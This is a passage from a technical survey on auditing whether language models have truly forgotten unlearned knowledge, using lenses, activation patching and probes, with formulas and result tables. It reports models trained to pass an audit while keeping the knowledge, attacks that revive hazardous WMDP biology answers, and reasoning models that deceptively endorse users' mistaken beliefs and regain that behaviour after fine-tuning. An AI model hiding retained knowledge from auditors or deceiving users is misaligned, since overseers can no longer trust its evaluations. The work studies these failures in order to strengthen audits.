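| NPO | Lowers the forgotten answers' probability relative to the original model | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |

The lens found no such signal for similar authors who had never been in the training data, and it detected the target names more often than matched decoys. Refitting it after unlearning made little difference. These checks suggest that the positive scores are unlikely to be an artifact of the lens. NPO's median of 0.00 could mean either that NPO usually erases the association or that it moves the association somewhere the lens can't detect it.

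### Predicting what relearning brings back

If a high score reflects hidden retention, models with high scores should relearn faster. Song and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a sample of the unlearned models on some of the forgotten authors and asking about the others, much as Deeb and Roger did with unrelated facts. They also ran the same attack on the retain-only model. They counted an answer as revived if its word overlap with the correct answer was less than half the original model's before the attack and at least half afterward.

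Models with higher J-Access scores tended to recover in fewer training steps (rank correlation −0.70). They also tended to revive a larger share of answers in excess of the retain-only model's share, but this correlation was weaker, at +0.35. Within individual methods the second correlation averaged +0.45, and it rose to +0.71 when the target words included words from the answers as well as names. But it was only +0.18 among models that had passed TOFU's statistical comparison with the retain-only model. An auditor would most want to tell those models apart, because ordinary tests have already rejected the others.

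Recovery speed is also an imperfect measure of what a model has retained, because two models whose outputs contain no information about the answer can still differ in how fast they relearn it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives an example that amounts to a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that outputs $abx$ and should output $x$. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the output is always zero, but one training step sets $a$ to 1 and solves the task. With both weights at zero, the output is also always zero, but training can't start because changing either weight alone has no effect.

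J-Access could not predict which facts would return after the attack. The version of the score that Song and colleagues specified in advance correctly ranked pairs of one answer that returned and one that did not 50.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. The logit lens ranked them correctly 54.8% of the time, and the probability the model gave to the answer before the attack did so 58.2% of the time.

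Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning often disables a route that many facts share, so relearning a few authors restores it for the rest. The order in which particular facts return would then depend mostly on the attack. This would also explain why Deeb and Roger could recover facts unrelated to the ones they trained on. If so, the score is useful for comparing whole models, but a positive result for one author is poor evidence that facts about that author will return.

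### Patching hidden states into the original model

Both lenses rely on a fixed translation, which fails if unlearning has changed how the model represents a fact. *Activation patching* uses the later layers of a working model to interpret the hidden state instead. In its general form, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines it, a tester runs a model on an input $x$, replaces some of its internal values with values from another run, and measures the change in its output:

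$$s=M(f(x))-M(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h]})).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $S$ is the part whose values the tester replaces, $\tilde h$ is the replacement, and $M$ is a measure such as the log-probability of the correct answer.

Lee and colleagues use this to calculate the *Unlearning Depth Score* (UDS). They insert hidden states from the unlearned model into the original model, which still has the knowledge needed to interpret them. If the original model can still predict the answer, the inserted states must be compatible with that answer. If its prediction gets much worse, the inserted states lack something that the original model's own states had.

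The tester takes the question and its full correct answer and marks the key phrase in the answer, such as "historical fiction". The original model reads this text and predicts each token of the phrase from the true text before it. The tester records the log-probability of each token, $s_t$.

Next, the retain-only model reads the same text. The tester copies its hidden states at layer $\ell$, at the positions that predict the key phrase, into the same places in the original model. If the log-probabilities are now $s^{\text{ret}}_{\ell,t}$, the average drop over the $T$ tokens of the phrase is

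$$D^{\text{ret}}_\ell=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t-s^{\text{ret}}_{\ell,t}\right).$$

This is the damage caused by using hidden states from the retain-only model, which never learned the fact. The calculation excludes layers where the damage is 0.05 or less, because the retain-only model's states work almost as well there as the original model's.

The tester then repeats the transplant with hidden states from the unlearned model, which gives $D^{\text{unl}}_\ell$. The score for the fact is a weighted average over the remaining layers:

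$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_\ell D^{\text{ret}}_\ell\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(D^{\text{unl}}_\ell/D^{\text{ret}}_\ell,\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_\ell D^{\text{ret}}_\ell}.$$

The clipping sets negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. A score of 0 means the unlearned model's states did no damage, and 1 means they did at least as much damage as the retain-only model's states at every layer. The model's overall score is the average over facts.

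Lee and colleagues give figures for one fact, with the answer "historical fiction", in a model unlearned with IdkDPO.

| Layer | Drop with retain-only states | Drop with unlearned states | Ratio after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

The drops add up to 4.249 with retain-only states and 0.862 with unlearned states, counting the negative value as zero. Dividing the second sum by the first gives 0.203, close to the 0.209 that Lee and colleagues obtained from all layers. By this measure, unlearning removed about a fifth of what distinguished the original model from the retain-only one.

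A comparable score based on the logit lens was 0.801 for the same fact. By this score, the knowledge was completely erased at layers 7 to 13, but patching showed a loss of 23% or less. The original model's later layers could evidently still use hidden states that its output layer couldn't read directly.

### How well the depth score tracks real training

Lee and colleagues checked the scale on models trained on all, some or none of the 20 authors, so they knew how much each model had learned.

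| Share of the forget set missing from training | 1B parameters | 3B parameters | 8B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row must be 1 because that model supplied the baseline. The middle rows are more informative. The scores rise in the right order at every size and roughly match the share of missing material.

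They also compared measures on 30 models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that had not. They define faithfulness as the probability that a measure correctly orders one model from each group, where 0.5 is chance. UDS scored 0.971 and the logit lens 0.927. Centered kernel alignment, which compares the overall geometry of two models' hidden states, scored 0.648. Unlearning can change that geometry without removing a fact, so similarity to the retain-only model is weak evidence about what a model knows.

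A further test supports the idea that relearning often restores access to knowledge the model still had. After one pass of training on the forget set, word overlap with the correct answers rose far more in unlearned models than in the retain-only model, while UDS changed by similar amounts in both. On a scale where 1 means equal changes, word overlap scored 0.20 and UDS 0.90.

The score can also show which kinds of fact a method affects. In one model trained to say "I don't know", UDS averaged 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but 0.025 for people's names and 0.038 for titles. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but has no particular relation to a name.

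UDS and J-Access broadly agree. Song and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.72 between them, which is negative because a high UDS means erasure and a high J-Access means retention. The two scores can still point to different conclusions about the same method. Lee and colleagues selected the best version of each method by ordinary measures. Their UNDIAL model had a UDS of 0.871, which suggests extensive erasure, but UNDIAL's median J-Access was 0.88, close to the original model's. Their NPO model had a lower UDS of 0.619, although NPO's median J-Access was at the retain-only level. A median over many models may differ from the result for one selected model, but neither score alone is a safe basis for ranking methods.

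### Training a model to pass the audit

Low J-Access generally went with less recovery, so a developer might try to improve unlearning by training for a low score. Song and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for target words that could be found with the Jacobian lens. They tried penalty weights of 0, 5 and 10, each with three random seeds. The table compares the results with models that reached their scores through other unlearning methods.

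| Model | J-Access | UDS | Answers revived by relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, low UDS | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| Gradient difference, high UDS | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| RMU, low UDS | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| RMU, high UDS | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 2.0% |

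The penalty lowered the audit score from 0.67 to 0.55, but relearning revived a larger share of answers, up from 0.283 to 0.387. UDS hardly changed. Song and colleagues conclude that training hid the knowledge from the audit without deleting it. This is plausible because training can lower a word's rank in the lens by moving the hidden state slightly, which is much easier than finding and removing everything the weights hold about an author.

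The experiment is small and doesn't explain why recovery increased instead of staying the same. The penalty also lowered general performance, from 0.53 to 0.47 on TOFU's measure. But the other rows make it unlikely that the relearning attack simply revived answers in every model. Gradient difference, which doesn't train against the lens, produced one model with a low J-Access score, a high UDS and almost no revival. The paper gives no general performance figure for the RMU models, so damage could account for some of their resistance to relearning.

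A low J-Access score therefore means much less if the developer used the lens during training. Lee and colleagues did not train any models against UDS, which might be just as easy to game.

### When a readout finds nothing

Even without such training, hidden states can lack an answer that the weights still hold. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* illustrates this with a different readout for multiple-choice questions, which uses the hidden state at the end of each option. It finds a direction by averaging the differences between correct and incorrect options over other questions, then picks the option that lies furthest along that direction. In one test, ten questions were enough to find the direction, and they supply at most 20 bits.

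On biology questions that Zephyr-7B had known, this readout picked the correct option 91% of the time before RMU and 46% afterwards. In Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 85% to 39%, close to its 35% on questions the model had never known. The paper treats the drop as evidence of erasure, but ablation succeeded against RMU on Zephyr-7B, which suggests the weights still held the answers.

Patching has the same limitation. Transplanting RMU's disruptive signal into the original model should damage its predictions too, so UDS could be high even if the unlearned model's later layers still store the facts. Because UDS is clipped, a model whose hidden states are complete noise can also score 1, the same as a perfectly unlearned model. Lee and colleagues advise testers to check general performance alongside the score.

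### What the tester still supplies

Neither audit trains anything on the forgotten answers, but both require the auditor to know them. J-Access needs a list of target words, which isn't used to compute the hidden states or fit the lens, so the list can't introduce a name that wasn't already there. The only error it can introduce is counting a chance match as a hit. Chance matches are equally possible in the retain-only model, so subtracting that model's hit rate removes them on average.

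UDS supplies more of the answer, because the model reads the true answer up to the token it has to predict. In the name Hsiao Yun-Hwa, for example, it has already read "Hsiao" when it has to predict "Yun-Hwa". The retain-only model reads the same earlier tokens. If they make the rest of the name easy to guess, the retain-only model's hidden states do little damage to the prediction, and UDS gives the layer a low weight or drops it.

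The original model is a larger concern, since it contains the answers and is used to decode the transplanted states. The patch replaces the hidden states only at the positions that predict the answer, so the original model's later layers can still attend to its own hidden states for the question and retrieve the answer from them. The baseline again helps, because the same retrieval can happen when the transplanted states come from the retain-only model, and layers where it does get little weight.

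But the retain-only baseline doesn't correct for every error. Suppose unlearning has erased an author's birthplace but left the hidden states that identify the author. Those states might cause the original model to retrieve the birthplace from its own weights. The retain-only model was never trained on the author, so its states would not have this effect, and UDS would wrongly count the birthplace as retained. A better reference would be a model trained on everything about the author except the birthplace. With TOFU, training one would take little compute.

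The last layer is also worth examining separately, because it has about 40% of the weight in the worked example and only the output layer follows it. Its ratio therefore mostly reflects what the unlearned model would output if a prompt gave it the start of the answer. That is still evidence of retention, but a tester could get it without reading the model's hidden states.

Without a retain-only model, the tester can't measure how large a drop to expect when a model lacks the fact. Lee and colleagues tried leaving out the first set of transplants and averaging the drops caused by the unlearned model's states. This ranked 150 unlearned models almost the same way as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But an average drop is hard to interpret on its own. For example, the drop of 0.436 at layer 15 means that the probability of each answer token fell by a factor of about 1.5.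 That might look like substantial forgetting, but the comparison with the retain-only model shows that a complete lack of the fact would have lowered the probability by a factor of about 5.5.

J-Access has no zero point without a model that lacks the knowledge. Matched decoy names can show whether the lens finds the forgotten name unusually often, but not how often such a model would infer it from clues in the question. With Zephyr-7B and WMDP, a tester could therefore use patching to rank several unlearned versions of the model, but couldn't tell whether the best one had lost most of the knowledge or very little.

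## Training a linear probe on an unlearned model

The logit lens and the Jacobian lens apply a fixed translation to hidden states, so they can miss a fact that the model holds along an unexpected direction. A linear probe is instead trained on hidden states with labels, such as "true" and "false", to find the direction that best separates the two groups. This makes a probe more flexible than a lens, but its results are harder to interpret, because training on the labels can give the probe answers that the model had lost.

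### Setting up a probe

The tester first chooses what the probe will predict. In *LUMOS* (2026), the probe predicts whether an answer is correct. Each question gives two examples, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The answers come from the model's own replies where possible. For a multiple-choice test such as WMDP, the probe can predict the letter of the correct option.

Next, the tester chooses which activations the probe will read. These are usually the last token's, because only they are computed from the whole text. The tester doesn't know in advance which layer is best, so they train a separate probe at each one. *LUMOS* then picks the layer that does best on a development set, which is a set of questions used for neither training nor testing. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports the highest test accuracy at any layer, which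 is simpler but can inflate the score, because a layer may do well by chance.

The tester then splits the facts into training and test groups. If one wording of a fact is in the training group and another is in the test group, the probe may only need to memorize that fact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides its questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four. For TOFU, splitting by author is even safer, because one fact about an author can make another easier to predict.

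The probe itself is a logistic classifier. It turns a hidden state $h$ into the probability that the label is "true":

$$p(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training chooses the direction $w$ and the constant $b$. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does this by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\log p(h_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\bigr]+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

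where $y_i$ is 1 for a true example and 0 for a false one. The last term penalises large weights, and the development set determines its strength, $\alpha$. The penalty matters because a hidden state has thousands of numbers, while the training set may have only a few hundred examples. Without it, a probe could fit almost any labels, even random ones. For a four-option question, the probe has one $w$ and one $b$ for each letter and picks the letter with the highest score.

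Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and training gives $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-0.5$. A true statement with the hidden state $(1.5,\,0.5)$ gets $3-0.5-0.5=2$, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88. A false statement with the hidden state $(0.5,\,1.5)$ gets $1-1.5-0.5=-1$, and $\sigma(-1)$ is about 0.27, so the probe classifies both correctly.

A full test could use a model that has unlearned 20 TOFU authors, with 20 facts about each. The tester writes one true and one false statement per fact, which makes 800 statements. The statements about 12 authors (480 statements) are used for training, those about another four for development, and those about the last four for testing. Suppose the probe gives the true statement the higher score for 64 of the 80 test facts. Guessing would get about 40, give or take four or five. If the same procedure gets 74 on the original model and 46 on the retain-only model,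 the unlearned model has kept $(64-46)/(74-46)$, or about 64%, of the difference between them. The 80 facts concern only four people, so the tester should repeat the test with other splits before trusting that figure.

A tester can also leave the forgotten facts out of the probe's training data. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* studies a network trained on sequences that follow a set of rules, then trained further on sequences that use only some of them. It trains probes on the kept rules and tests them on the deleted ones. With TOFU, a tester could train a truth probe on statements about authors the model still knows and test it on statements about the forgotten ones. If the probe succeeded, it would be hard to argue that it had learned the forgotten facts from its labels. A failure would be less informative, because the probe works only if the model represents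 both groups in the same way.

### Subject, truth and answer

A successful probe on the unlearned Harry Potter model could have detected whether a prompt is about Harry Potter, whether a statement about Harry is true, or who Harry's best friend is. Only the last two are relevant to whether the model has kept the knowledge.

Detecting that a question is about Harry Potter is easy, since the name is in the prompt. A model can do this without storing any information about what happens in the books, and a model trained to refuse such questions has to do it.

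To test for truth, the tester uses the probe to distinguish true statements, such as "Harry Potter's best male friend is Ron", from false ones, such as "Harry Potter's best male friend is Draco". Both are about Harry Potter, so the probe can't separate them by subject, but it might still rely on something other than truth, such as which name is more common. It might also detect which answer the unlearning suppressed, since NPO lowers the probability of the forgotten answer. If it can, the weights still carry information about which answer that was.

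A probe for the missing answer reads the hidden state before the answer appears and must predict the answer, such as "Ron". This is a more demanding test than checking whether the model recognises the name, because the model must already have retrieved it. Most such probes choose from a short list of options, but *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trains decoders that generate the answer as text.

### Probes for the forgotten answers

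When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP, they used probes to check whether unlearning had removed knowledge or only hidden it. An early version of their paper describes CUT, a forerunner of RMU that shifts hidden states for hazardous text along the difference between "You are an expert at" a subject and "You are a novice at" it. They trained four-way probes at every layer of two unlearned models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, and tested the probes on the other half. Accuracy was only slightly above chance for both subjects and both models. They concluded that CUT does more than superficially mask the information.

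In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) also found that their probes recovered no meaningful information from RMU itself. But directional ablation restored RMU's biology answers, so the weights still held knowledge that the probes had missed. The probes probably missed it because RMU's noise keeps later layers from retrieving it.

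Jang and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods by their written answers and by the logits for A, B, C and D. The two scores were highly correlated, so refusals and odd formatting were mostly not masking correct answers. With RMU, the model gave a valid letter for fewer than 40% of the biology questions. On those, the letter with the highest logit was right 39% of the time, and on the rest it was right 25% of the time, which is chance. The more likely explanation for this gap is that RMU disrupts some questions less than others, and those get both a valid letter and a better answer. Jang and colleagues instead read the higher figure as support for the idea that unlearning suppresses knowledge at the output, but if bad formatting had been masking the answers, accuracy by logits should have been above chance on the badly formatted questions too.

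The probe results cover two methods, RMU and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). The ELM version of Zephyr-7B scored about 30% on the biology questions. When Jang and colleagues put a passage of Hindi placeholder text before each question, it scored 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. This closed about three quarters of the gap, and probe accuracy was also high. Because the passage contains no biology, this is strong evidence that the model still had biology knowledge that it wasn't showing. The same passage raised the scores of ELM versions of three other models to between 47% and 59%, but hardly changed RMU's score.

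A probe's result therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. A tester who had probed ELM only on the plain questions would probably have reported that little knowledge remained.

### Finding a direction without labels

Labels can teach a probe the answers, and one way to avoid this is to train the probe without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

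The tester takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Ron Harry Potter's best male friend?", and completes it once with "Yes" and once with "No". The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is the final word. To remove it, the tester subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. A linear probe then turns the two results into probabilities, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version being true and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

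$$\bigl[p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. It would also be zero if the probe always output 0.5, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. With $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$, the loss is $0.01+0.04=0.05$. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25. The probe's final probability for "Yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is 0.85 in the first case.

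This procedure trains the probe without the correct answers. Swapping the two sides of the probe's division leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which side means "true". Someone has to choose, which takes at most one bit of information. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on each test set. This can raise the measured accuracy slightly on a short test. Someone guessing at random on 100 questions would average about 54% if they could reverse all their answers whenever that gave a higher score.

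On ten datasets, mostly ordinary tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. The models' own outputs, adjusted so that both answers came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. In a second experiment, which is closer to the problem of unlearning, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage more wrong answers. In one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of the outputs from 80.4% to 70.9% but didn't lower the accuracy of CCS, which went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

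Features other than truth can minimize the CCS loss just as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the two versions, and the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. Suppose the two versions name different options, and the probe gives 1 to the longer option and 0 to the shorter one. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and it is always confident, so its loss is zero. If the correct option tends to be longer, as in WMDP, this probe will score above chance. CCS does not give the probe the answers directly, but the tester still has to show that the direction it finds represents truth.

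### Both kinds of probe on the Harry Potter model

Lynch and colleagues compared labelled probes and CCS on 1,239 two-option trivia questions, using one probe per layer at the last token. Each question had an easy and a hard version, and the wrong options in the hard version were more plausible and more closely related to Harry Potter. For CCS, they used the training labels only to decide which side was "true".

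| Probe | Questions | Unlearned model against the original | Probes against the models' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | Easy | Similar accuracy | Both well above the original model's answers |
| With labels | Hard | Lower, by a fairly small margin | Both above the original model's answers |
| CCS | Easy | Similar, but much worse at some layers | Both above the original model's answers |
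| CCS | Hard | No clear pattern across layers | Each barely matches its own model's answers |

The easy questions only weakly support Lynch and colleagues' conclusion that the unlearned model represents this knowledge about as well as the original does. As with steering, the books' vocabulary may be enough, because if the wrong option has little to do with the books, a probe only has to detect which option is associated with Harry Potter. This shortcut is less useful on the hard questions, where the unlearned model did worse than the original. It may have lost some of the detail while keeping most of the vocabulary.

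The labelled probes on the unlearned model were also more accurate than the original model's own answers. The original model may contain more knowledge than its multiple-choice answers show, or the probes may have learned something from the labels, such as a pattern in how GPT-4 wrote the questions. Testing the probes on a model that was never trained on the books would help distinguish these explanations.

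The CCS results don't have the second problem, and they agree with the labelled probes on the easy questions. Lynch and colleagues suggest that at the layers where CCS did badly on the unlearned model, it may have found some other feature that satisfies its loss. This weakness, described above, makes CCS difficult to use as an audit, because a low score could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that CCS found a different feature.

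### Probes for the subject or the situation

Some studies report that information survives unlearning, but use labels that are not about the answers. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained probes to predict whether a text belongs to the forget set. They call the information about this label that the original and unlearned models share *residual knowledge*. To estimate it, they train one logistic probe on the original model's hidden states, $B$, and another on the unlearned model's, $U$, while pushing the two to make the same predictions:

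$$I_\cap=H(Y)-\min_{f_1,f_2}\tfrac12\bigl[H_{f_1}(Y\mid B)+H_{f_2}(Y\mid U)\bigr]\quad\text{with } f_1(B)=f_2(U).$$

Here $Y$ is the label, and $H_f$ is the average loss, in bits, when the probe $f$ predicts it. If half the texts belong to the forget set, the result can range from 0 to 1 bit. On TOFU, the estimates were as follows.

| Model | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO | RMU | Retrained without the forget set |
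|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Gemma, 9B | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to attack. The correlation between residual knowledge and attack success was 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for directional ablation. A standard test that uses a model's output probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data predicted the success of both attacks less well. Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in attack success unexplained.

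The name "residual knowledge" is misleading, because the probes are trained to predict whether the model was supposed to forget an author, not where the author was born or what they wrote. It is also unclear what the probes detect. The original model trained on all the authors alike, so nothing in that training marked some of them for removal. Names alone don't seem to explain the result, because a probe on the retrained model scores almost zero with the same names. Names may become easier to separate once a model has learned about the people. Training the probes on some authors and testing them on others would show whether they rely on names.

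RMU's low scores should also be interpreted cautiously, since its noise may obscure the label from the probe just as it obscured the answers in WMDP. Goel and colleagues note that their method gives a lower bound on the shared information. A low score therefore doesn't show that any information was removed, though a high score is a reason to suspect that some remains.

The label matters even more when the target of unlearning is a behaviour. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that often endorsed a user's mistaken belief when instructed to please the user. One of their methods trains a model to give the same answers with this instruction as it gave without it. The method lowered the rate of deceptive answers from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ-32B and from 50.4% to 2.5% in a version of DeepSeek-R1.

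After unlearning, a logistic probe could still distinguish prompts with the instruction from neutral ones, with an accuracy between 0.93 and 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. Tang and Khanna don't treat this as proof that the deceptive behaviour survived, because the probe was trained to predict the type of prompt. An honest model also has to process its instructions, so its hidden states should differ between the two types.

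To look for the behaviour itself, Tang and Khanna trained a probe to predict which questions the original model would answer deceptively. Its AUC was at most 0.68 for QwQ-32B and 0.58 for the other model, where 0.5 is chance. Because the probe could barely detect deception in the original models, it can't show whether unlearning removed it, and Tang and Khanna leave that question open.

Other evidence suggests that the change was shallow. At layer 8, the direction separating the two kinds of prompt was almost the same as before. At layer 56 of QwQ-32B, the average position of the pressured prompts along the original direction moved from +176 to −171, as if late layers were cancelling a signal that earlier layers still produced. Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples raised the share of answers flagged as deceptive from 1.1% to 65.2%. The same examples made the original model deceptive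 on only 44% of the questions it had previously answered honestly, so the fine-tuning probably restored an old behaviour as well as teaching a new one.

### A readable feature may not be one the model uses

A probe can find information in hidden states that has no effect on the model's output. The information may be a by-product of some other computation, in which case the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of how the model answers questions.

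To check whether the model uses the feature a probe has found, the tester usually ablates the probe's direction $w$ and asks the questions again. If the model's accuracy falls much further than it does after ablating random directions, the model was using something along $w$. If accuracy doesn't change, the model may not use the feature, or it may also carry the same information along other directions.

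This check is awkward on an unlearned model, which already answers the questions wrongly and so has little accuracy left to lose. The tester can run it on the original model instead, if the same $w$ also works as a probe there. The tester can also restore the correct answers first. With RMU, for example, the tester could ablate the disruptive direction so that the model answers correctly, then remove $w$ as well and see whether the model answers wrongly again.

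The labels can also come from the model's behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copies hidden states from a run in which a model reasons step by step into a run in which it answers immediately. It labels each state by whether copying it made the immediate answer correct, which happened for 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe trained on these labels predicts whether copying a state will make the answer correct.

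A probe can reveal hidden retention even when the model doesn't use the information it finds, because a model that suppresses an answer is by definition not using it in its normal output. If a probe can predict the birthplace of an author the model was trained to forget, and neither the prompt nor the probe's training labels could have supplied it, then the information came from the model's weights. Removing the feature shows whether it affects behaviour, but not where the probe's answer came from.

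## How a trained probe can learn the answers itself

When a trained probe finds an answer that unlearning was meant to remove, the model may have retained it, or the probe may have learned it from its training labels. These explanations are hard to separate because, in one sense, the hidden states of every model, even an untrained one, contain all the answers.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of this for probes that look for grammar in BERT, an early language model. A model with fixed weights computes a hidden state from the text alone, so by the data processing inequality the hidden state can't contain more information about an answer than the text does. It contains exactly as much if different texts always produce different hidden states, as they almost certainly do, because someone could then in principle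 work out the text from the hidden state.

Each of the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set has one correct answer. Even a network with random weights would turn these questions into 400 different vectors, so its hidden state would determine the answer. A probe that memorised which answer goes with each vector would score 100% on these questions.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that finding information in a representation is the same as learning the task, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can. Their experiments suggest how much of a probe's success can come from the words alone. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's hidden states carried more usable information about parts of speech in only five of 11 languages, and at most 12% more about grammatical relations between words.

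This advice suits someone studying language. But an auditor wants to know what the weights hold, and the theorem treats the weights as fixed numbers, which can't carry information about anything.

### Why success on unrelated facts still counts

By Deeb and Roger's definition, the weights carry information about a fact only if a different fact would have produced different weights. Suppose a tester splits the facts into a training group $T$ and a test group $V$. The probe's predictions for the test group, $\hat Y_V$, depend on the questions $Q$, the training labels $Y_T$ and the weights $W$, so

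$$I(\hat Y_V;Y_V)\le I(Q,Y_T;Y_V)+I(W;Y_V\mid Q,Y_T).$$

The term $I(Q,Y_T;Y_V)$ measures the information that the questions and training labels give about the test answers without any model. The term $I(W;Y_V\mid Q,Y_T)$ measures the additional information in the weights, which is hidden retention. If the facts are birth years assigned at random to invented people, the questions and training labels give no information about the test answers. Any reliable success above chance must therefore come from the weights, however large the probe is.

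Real facts are rarely so unrelated. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, examined a common way of measuring what BERT knows, in which researchers tune a prompt on some facts and test it on others. The method assumes that knowing Dante was born in Florence doesn't help predict where John Donne was born. To test this assumption, they fitted two simple classifiers that don't use a language model.

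Choosing the most common answer for each kind of fact was right 17.3% of the time. A classifier that also learned which words in a name go with which answers was right 24.6% of the time, not far below the 31.1% that BERT scored with handwritten prompts. It reached 62% on questions about manufacturers, because names like "Chevrolet Impala" include the manufacturer. Zhong and colleagues' tuned prompts raised BERT's score to 48.6%, but tuned prompts also recovered some facts from a network with random weights, so part of the 48.6% probably came from the training facts.

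### How the labels supply answers

The easiest leak to overlook occurs when the same fact appears in different words in both the training and test groups. Suppose a question set has 100 facts with two wordings each, and the tester randomly puts 160 of the 200 questions in the training group and the other 40 in the test group. Each test question has about an 80% chance that its other wording is in the training group. A probe that matches the two wordings when it can, and otherwise guesses among four options, scores about $0.80+0.20\times0.25=85\%$ on a model that retains none of the facts.

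Facts about one person can also predict each other. If the training labels show that an author was born in Lyon, a probe can learn to associate the author's name with France and then choose "French" as the author's first language. Suppose the test has four questions about each author, and the training labels reveal the answer to one. A probe that gets that one right and guesses the other three will average 1.75 correct answers out of four, or 44%, compared with 25% from guessing alone.

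A skewed set of answers has a similar effect without any overlap between people. In the data that Zhong and colleagues studied, 60% of the answers about native language were "French". A probe trained on these labels can score about 60% by always answering "French".

Larger probes can learn more complicated patterns. Suppose a test covers 20 authors and five kinds of question, such as genre and birthplace, and the hidden states represent the author and the kind of question separately. For each possible answer, a linear probe adds a score for the author to a score for the kind of question, so it has about 25 scores to adjust. A larger probe can store a separate answer for each of the 100 combinations and reuse it when the same question appears in different words.

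The tester can also leak answers by training a probe at every layer and reporting the one that scores best on the test questions. On 80 four-option questions, a probe that guesses at random scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The best of 32 such probes would average about 35% if their guesses were independent. Probes at neighbouring layers give similar results, so picking the best layer usually inflates the score by less than this.

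### A text decoder trained on the forget set

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports leakage that linear probes had missed, and its design raises most of these problems. For each layer of an unlearned model, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues trained a new output matrix to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. Each matrix started as a copy of the model's output layer. They trained it for up to 50 passes over 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the other 20%.

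They used three benchmarks. For TOFU, another model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one. They rewrote WMDP's biology questions so that the model had to write an answer, which a language model then graded. The third benchmark, MUSE-News, tests whether a model has forgotten a collection of news articles. The model must continue 100 articles word for word and answer 100 questions about the news.

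On TOFU, almost all the methods leaked more from hidden layers than from outputs. On MUSE-News, the NPO model reproduced almost none of the articles' text, but the decoders recovered a significant amount from several layers. On WMDP, RMU leaked substantially more to the trained decoders than NPO did, even though its multiple-choice score was lower (31.2% against 42.5%) and earlier linear probes had detected little in it.

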